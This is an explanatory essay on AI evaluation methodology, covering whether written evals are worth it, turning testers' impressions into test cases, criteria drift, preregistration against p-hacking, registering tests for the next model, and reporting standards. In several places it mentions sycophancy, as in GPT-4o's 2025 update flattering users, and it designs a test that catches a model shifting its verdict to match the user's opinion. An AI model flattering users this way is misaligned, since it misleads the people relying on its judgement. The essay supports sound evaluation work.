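In 2025, people who build AI products argued publicly about whether written tests were worth the trouble. LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* reports that the sceptics' main example was Claude Code, which had supposedly succeeded without any. LangWatch, which sells testing software, replied that most teams aren't building a coding agent.

The sceptics have a strong case, because programmers who build a coding tool use it all day on real work and notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for. They can also tell whether the tool fits the way they work, which Itzhak and colleagues' volunteers named most often as the quality benchmarks miss. A team that writes its tests first can only cover the failures it has already imagined, and OpenAI's tests did not cover sycophancy.

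Tests can also be useless in practice. Steve's Blog describes "eval theatre", in which a team's score rises slightly, but no one can explain what it measures, and a drop would not have changed any decision. The blog attributes the backlash to this practice, not to testing itself.

People who want written tests can accept most of that. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that teams get "surprisingly far" at first with manual testing and intuition, since early changes tend to have large effects. But when users later report that a product feels worse, a team relying on these methods can't tell a real decline from noise. It may also need weeks to assess a new model, while a team with tests can adapt to one in days. Willison (2025), who had faulted OpenAI for overruling its testers, wrote two months later that a robust approach to testing was the most important difference between reliable AI systems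 and ones whose builders just hope for the best.

Claude Code is also a weaker example than the sceptics thought. According to Anthropic, it began with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users. The team later added tests, first for narrow qualities such as brevity and then for habits such as overcomplicating code. Daily use didn't catch every problem either, since Anthropic's staff and tests both missed the reasoning bug of 2026.

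A live A/B test needs days or weeks and many users, and it measures only what the team chose to record. GPT-4o's update did well in an A/B test, so the episode supports listening to experienced testers but not replacing written tests with user ratings.

How much a team can rely on daily use depends mainly on whether its members resemble its customers. Programmers can judge a coding assistant, but they may not notice a dangerous answer from a medical assistant they build. A small team whose new product has large, obvious faults can reasonably put off writing many tests, but a team with millions of users has more to lose from a decline too small for any one person to notice.

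Shreya Shankar, a Berkeley researcher who teaches a course on testing AI products, defends written tests but accepts that nobody can write a complete set in advance. The profile *Shreya Shankar* summarises her idea of criteria drift, in which people change their minds about what a good answer is as they read more answers. She concludes that teams have to keep revising their tests, and suggests reading examples until no new kinds of failure appear, instead of stopping at a fixed number. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, warn that testing tools lead teams to use ready-made metrics before they have looked at their own data. A general helpfulness score, for instance, could easily have risen with GPT-4o's update.

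### From an impression to a test case

When a tester says that a new version "feels off", the first step is to find conversations that gave that impression and work out what they have in common. If the model seems too eager to agree, the team could collect 100 business plans and ask the model to judge each one twice, once for a user who loves the plan and once for a user who doubts it. The model fails a case if its verdict changes with the user's opinion.

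The team should run the old version too, since it may have had the same habit. If the old version fails 5 of the 100 cases and the new one fails 15, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, even ignoring that both versions judged the same plans. Other people can then check the tester's impression against these results.

A model could pass this test by never changing its verdict, so the team also needs cases where the user points out a real flaw and the verdict should change. Anthropic faced the same problem when it taught Claude when to search the web. Testing only questions that needed a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so Anthropic also included questions that Claude should answer from memory.

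Anthropic suggests including a case only if two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes, and writing a correct answer to prove that the task is possible. If another language model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its scores. Each case also needs several runs, because one success after a fix is weak evidence that the problem is gone. An assistant that handles a request correctly 75% of the time will get it right three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³).

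*Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, builds tests from real users' projects and can replay them whenever it changes the model. The company gets results on quality, speed and cost in under six hours, and it uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further development.

Criteria drift affects these tests too. After reading 50 verdicts on business plans, a reviewer may decide that a warm tone is harmless and that only a changed recommendation should count as a failure. The team can adopt the new rule, but it then has to rescore the saved answers from both versions. Otherwise, a change in the reviewer's standard will look like a change in the model.

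## Fixing the test and the decision rule in advance

A team that changes its scoring rule partway through a test can mislead itself even if it rescores both versions, because it may settle on the rule that makes the new version win. Any choice made after seeing results carries this risk. Suppose a researcher tries 11 configurations of a test, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and none of them has a real effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. A paper that describes only the configuration that appeared to succeed will look just like a paper about a real effect.

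Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With 11 tests, a threshold of 5% divided by 11, or about 0.45%, brings the overall risk back to 5%. But readers can't apply the correction unless they know how many tests the researcher ran. Even the researcher may not know the right number, because someone who ran a single analysis might have chosen a different analysis if the data had looked different.

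Preregistration means making a dated record of the test, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the results. Readers can then check whether the reported test is the planned one. Medical researchers have registered trials on ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000. Psychologists adopted the practice later, as evidence grew that many published findings were unreliable. In a large 2015 project that repeated published experiments, 97% of the originals had reported significant results but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This may be because registration prevents false successes, although more careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

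### The choices an AI test adds

Vaccaro lists about 30 choices that can change the result of an experiment with AI agents, including the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the token budget. If a language model judges the answers, the researcher also chooses the judge and its instructions. The researcher also decides whether to drop refusals and unreadable answers, ask again, or count them as failures, and each option may give a different score.

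To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 configurations. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between the models. But a researcher could have picked three models that all showed a human-like bias and presented them as a robustness check.

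Another run of a language model may cost pennies, so expense discourages this kind of search less than it does in experiments with people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends that a registration define in advance the whole family of comparisons the error rate has to cover.

A standard benchmark reduces a developer's choices but doesn't eliminate them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified, complains that Anthropic, a competitor, has changed its method for that benchmark in nearly every release since Claude 3.7. Each change may have been an improvement, but fixing the method before the new model's first run would at least show that nobody chose it for the score it produced.

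### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. With a released language model, a researcher can get the data in minutes, look at them, and then register a plan that is sure to succeed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop the test on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run it on the first of these to be released. Researchers outside the company that makes the model can't have tuned a prompt to it before registering, because they didn't have access to it.

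They tried the idea on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI-written ones should be zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so any apparent benefit from an imaginary diet programme between the two days would be false.

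Thomas and colleagues then took the role of a researcher who wanted to find an effect. They used 11 configurations, including a plain prompt, prompts that hinted at the desired answer, prompts with worked examples, different temperatures, and batches of ten items. They counted a false success whenever a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

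After testing 14 existing models, they registered the protocol on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model to appear was Grok 4.20, six days later. As a follow-up, they tested five later models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.5, Grok 4.3 and two versions of Claude Opus, 4.7 and 4.8. For each false success, they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model:

| Test | False successes | Failed on the next model |
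|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The seven cases in the last row are false successes with GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration. The first two rows also include these cases. GPT 5.4 was so new that the registration didn't list it among the models already tested. Using GPT 5.3 Chat as the earlier model instead gives five false successes, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20.

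The peer reviews are the clearest example of a false finding that depends on one model. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 13 of the 100 reviews AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and none when it received them one at a time. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, called none of them AI-written even in batches. A researcher who had registered the batched version for the next model would not have reproduced the finding.

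The food diaries are weaker evidence because 53% is a very low bar for 100 pairs. A result would have to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 44 false successes did. About a quarter of all usable results in this task reached 53%, so if one model's result were unrelated to the next one's, about three quarters of the false successes would have failed to carry over, close to the 73% observed. Testing the same model on a fresh set of diaries might have exposed as many false successes. Registering the 53% bar prevented anyone from moving it later, but it was still too low.

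Thomas and colleagues also checked some ways of getting around the protocol. When the imagined researcher registered the configuration that had worked best so far, at least 60% of false successes still failed on the next model. When they considered one company's models at a time, at least half failed, though some of those groups were small. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. In food diaries resampled so that the second day really was lower more often, effects replicated on the next model about as often as in a second test of the same model.

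Waiting for a better model would not have been enough. None of the five follow-up models reached 3% on the peer reviews, but three reached 53% on the diaries in at least one configuration. A researcher free to search could therefore still have found something to report.

The method suits claims about language models in general. A team testing whether a prompt helps the model it already uses has to get fresh data from new tasks instead.

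### What reporting standards ask for

When a company decides whether a model is safe to release, its interpretation of the scores is often the easiest choice to revise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. One criterion requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If a developer says that low scores show a model is below a risk threshold, it must say which scores would have put the model above that threshold. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

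In the standard's hypothetical example, a company tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions. These include beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. The company may still change its interpretation if new information emerges, but it must acknowledge the change.

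Such a plan could also cover how a company follows up on its evidence. When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, it followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk. A plan written in advance could have required the same follow-up for everyone.

Vaccaro's 2026 template for experiments with AI agents has researchers state the exact model versions, word-for-word prompts, the judge's instructions and the rules for handling refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development, because a prompt that beat 14 others needs more scrutiny than a first attempt. A plan can have stages as long as it states the rule for moving between them, such as switching to harder tasks if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

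*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers running trials that compare people with and without AI register the protocol, report how closely they followed it and justify any departures. They should also decide beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice. If they have to change a measure during the study, they should report results for both the original and the changed measure. For new claims, the guidelines lower the usual significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. At 80% power, that takes about 70% more participants, which would be a serious burden for trials like METR's that already struggle to recruit.

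### How often people do it

Developers rarely seem to say in advance what would change their minds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been wrong. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not say how it would combine the results into a verdict.

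Three reports from spring 2025 on one kind of risk are a small and ageing sample, but they were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers' reports were probably no better. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole, which is hard to reduce to a formula. They suggest it could still publish a list of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, without promising to be bound by it.

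Nobody seems to have made a wider count. The large collection of published scores that Reuel and colleagues assembled can't provide one, because its cards don't record commitments made before a test and leave those to separate registries.

Some researchers register their AI experiments, with varying safeguards. The project behind *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tested a model for controlling robots, saved its decision rules in git, a system that records changes to files. It saved the rules between two minutes and 13 hours before the data they governed. Some verdicts were unflattering, including one that a comparison could not be settled within the budget. But people can rewrite a git history, and this project had done so once.

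A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, gives better protection because changing even one character of the file changes the code. The plan for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) was frozen with a hash on October 3, 2026, and the paper identifies ten training runs in one experiment as later additions. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so the date of that recording still has to be trustworthy. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), "preregistered" means that the researchers stored a hashed plan in their own repository. A public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted supplies a date that researchers can't alter.

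### A plan for testing a new prompt

Suppose a small company has an assistant that turns employees' questions into database queries, and wants to know whether a longer prompt would make it more accurate. The team collects 640 past questions, then writes and checks an answer for each. It uses 200 for development and holds back 440, keeping near-duplicates in the same group so that no held-back question closely repeats one used in development.

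The team tries eight drafts on the development questions. The best answers 78% correctly, compared with 73% for the current prompt. Since the best of eight drafts has probably been lucky, the team doesn't treat the 5-point lead as an estimate of the gain. It writes a plan for one test on the held-back questions and deposits it with a registry:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The 440 held-back questions, with a hash of the file |
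| System | One dated model version, with the same settings and harness for both prompts |
| Runs | Each prompt attempts every question once, in random order, on the same day |
| Scoring | A program compares the query's result with the checked answer |
| Problems | One retry after a server error; refusals and unreadable answers count as failures |
| Smallest gain worth having | 5 percentage points |
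| Decision rule | Adopt if the measured gain is at least 5 points and the 95% interval is above zero; reject if the whole interval is below 5 points; otherwise record "unsettled" and keep the current prompt |
| Stopping rule | Stop when both prompts have attempted all 440 questions; nobody sees a score before then |
| Earlier work | Eight drafts, with their development scores |
| Publication | The result goes on the company's blog, whatever it is |

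The longer prompt makes every request more expensive, and someone has to keep its extra instructions up to date. The team therefore decides that it is worth using only if at least five more questions in every hundred get a correct answer.

That figure also determines the number of questions. During development, the two prompts differed in outcome on 14% of questions. If they are really equally good, the standard error of a paired comparison is √(0.14 / n). For an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain in that case, the standard error has to be 5 / 2.8 points, which gives:

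n = 2.8² × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 440

If a prompt's true gain is exactly 5 points, just enough to justify adoption, its measured gain will fall short about half the time and the rule will reject it. The true gain would have to be about 6.5 points for an 80% chance of adoption.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking discoveries claimed by AI research agents, uses a stricter rule. The lower limit of the interval must reach the smallest useful gain, which here would require a measured gain of about 8.5 points. That is reasonable for a public claim of a discovery, but a company can accept being wrong more often because it can restore its old prompt in a minute.

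The stopping rule matters because scores fluctuate during a test. A team that checks after each 20% of the questions and stops at the first significant difference has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% if it checks only at the end. Running both prompts on the same day makes it less likely that a server fault will affect only one of them.

Suppose the new prompt correctly answers 33 questions that the current one gets wrong, and the current one correctly answers 29 that the new one gets wrong. The gain is 4 questions out of 440, or 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 4.4. The whole interval is below 5 points, so the team rejects the prompt. If the counts had been 40 and 26, the interval would have been −0.4 to 6.8 points and the result unsettled. Without a written rule, someone who had worked on the prompt for a week could easily have called that second result a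 promising 3-point gain.

The team publishes the rejection with both figures, the 5-point lead in development and the 0.9-point gain in the test. Others considering a similar prompt can then save themselves the work. If companies published only their successes, readers would overestimate how often rewriting a prompt helps. Once the team has read the answers, the 440 questions become development material, and the next test needs new ones.

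### Cost and speed

Vaccaro quotes economists who say that at "$1 and 30 seconds" per experiment, it is hard to see the benefit of registration. On this view, anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again, especially if the code is public. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes an endless search possible, and that public code shows only the configuration the researcher kept. The reply is convincing for a prompt chosen from many, because running the same prompt on the same tasks would repeat the lucky result. Re-running the test is a better check when it uses new tasks.

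The work of planning is a more serious drawback. The guidelines for randomized trials contain 33 items and acknowledge that some teams will find them demanding. They also argue against adopting only some of the items, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That may be right for a trial that will inform government policy, but a company testing a prompt doesn't need all 33. A single page that sets the tasks, scoring and decision rule in advance would remove most opportunities to pick a favourable result.

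AI can do some of the work, but it may not remove the delays. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a researcher's direction. All but two of the studies that used models had a plan registered before the first model call, including a budget and the conditions for abandoning the study. One study needed 21 rounds of review before approval, and the reviewers still found substantive problems in the second-to-last round. Two later changes to the plans were not recorded before the steps they governed.

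Fast releases make planning harder because a developer may have only days to test a model. But a company could reuse most of its plan. It could write its decision rule once, between releases, and apply it to each new model, which would leave less to argue about in the final days. Frequent releases help the next-model method because they shorten the wait. Someone who registered a plan on a random day during the period Thomas and colleagues studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

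### Surprises and loopholes

Researchers sometimes find important things they hadn't planned to look for. Registering tests in advance wouldn't have caught the flattery in GPT-4o's 2025 update unless OpenAI had thought to include a test for it, and a rule to release any model that passed its tests would have led to the same mistake. Researchers who preregister a study can still explore, but they are expected to label an unexpected finding as such and confirm it with a new test. A release plan can allow a tester's unease to delay a release while the team investigates, but require a separate test before anyone announces an unexpected improvement.

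A plan such as "We will test whether the new prompt improves quality" offers little protection because it doesn't specify the tasks, the measure or the size of the improvement. A useful check is whether two strangers with the same plan and data would reach the same verdict. Thomas and colleagues apply a similar standard to future models, saying that an outsider should be able to tell from the registration whether any new release qualifies and what happens if it gives too many unusable answers.

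Preregistration is better at stopping people from fooling themselves than at stopping fraud. A dishonest researcher could register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, and OSF eventually makes its registrations public, so this is risky but still possible. It is harder to prevent researchers from lying about when they collected the data or leaving failed drafts out of the development history.

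If a public plan contains the test questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. A team can instead publish a hash of the questions, keep the questions private, and release them afterwards so that anyone can confirm they match. The company that hosts the model still receives every question during the test. Thomas and colleagues used public data, and anyone can now read their registration, so a developer could in principle train a later model on both tasks. That is very unlikely to have happened in the six days before Grok 4.20 came out, but a test meant to last for a year would need private questions.
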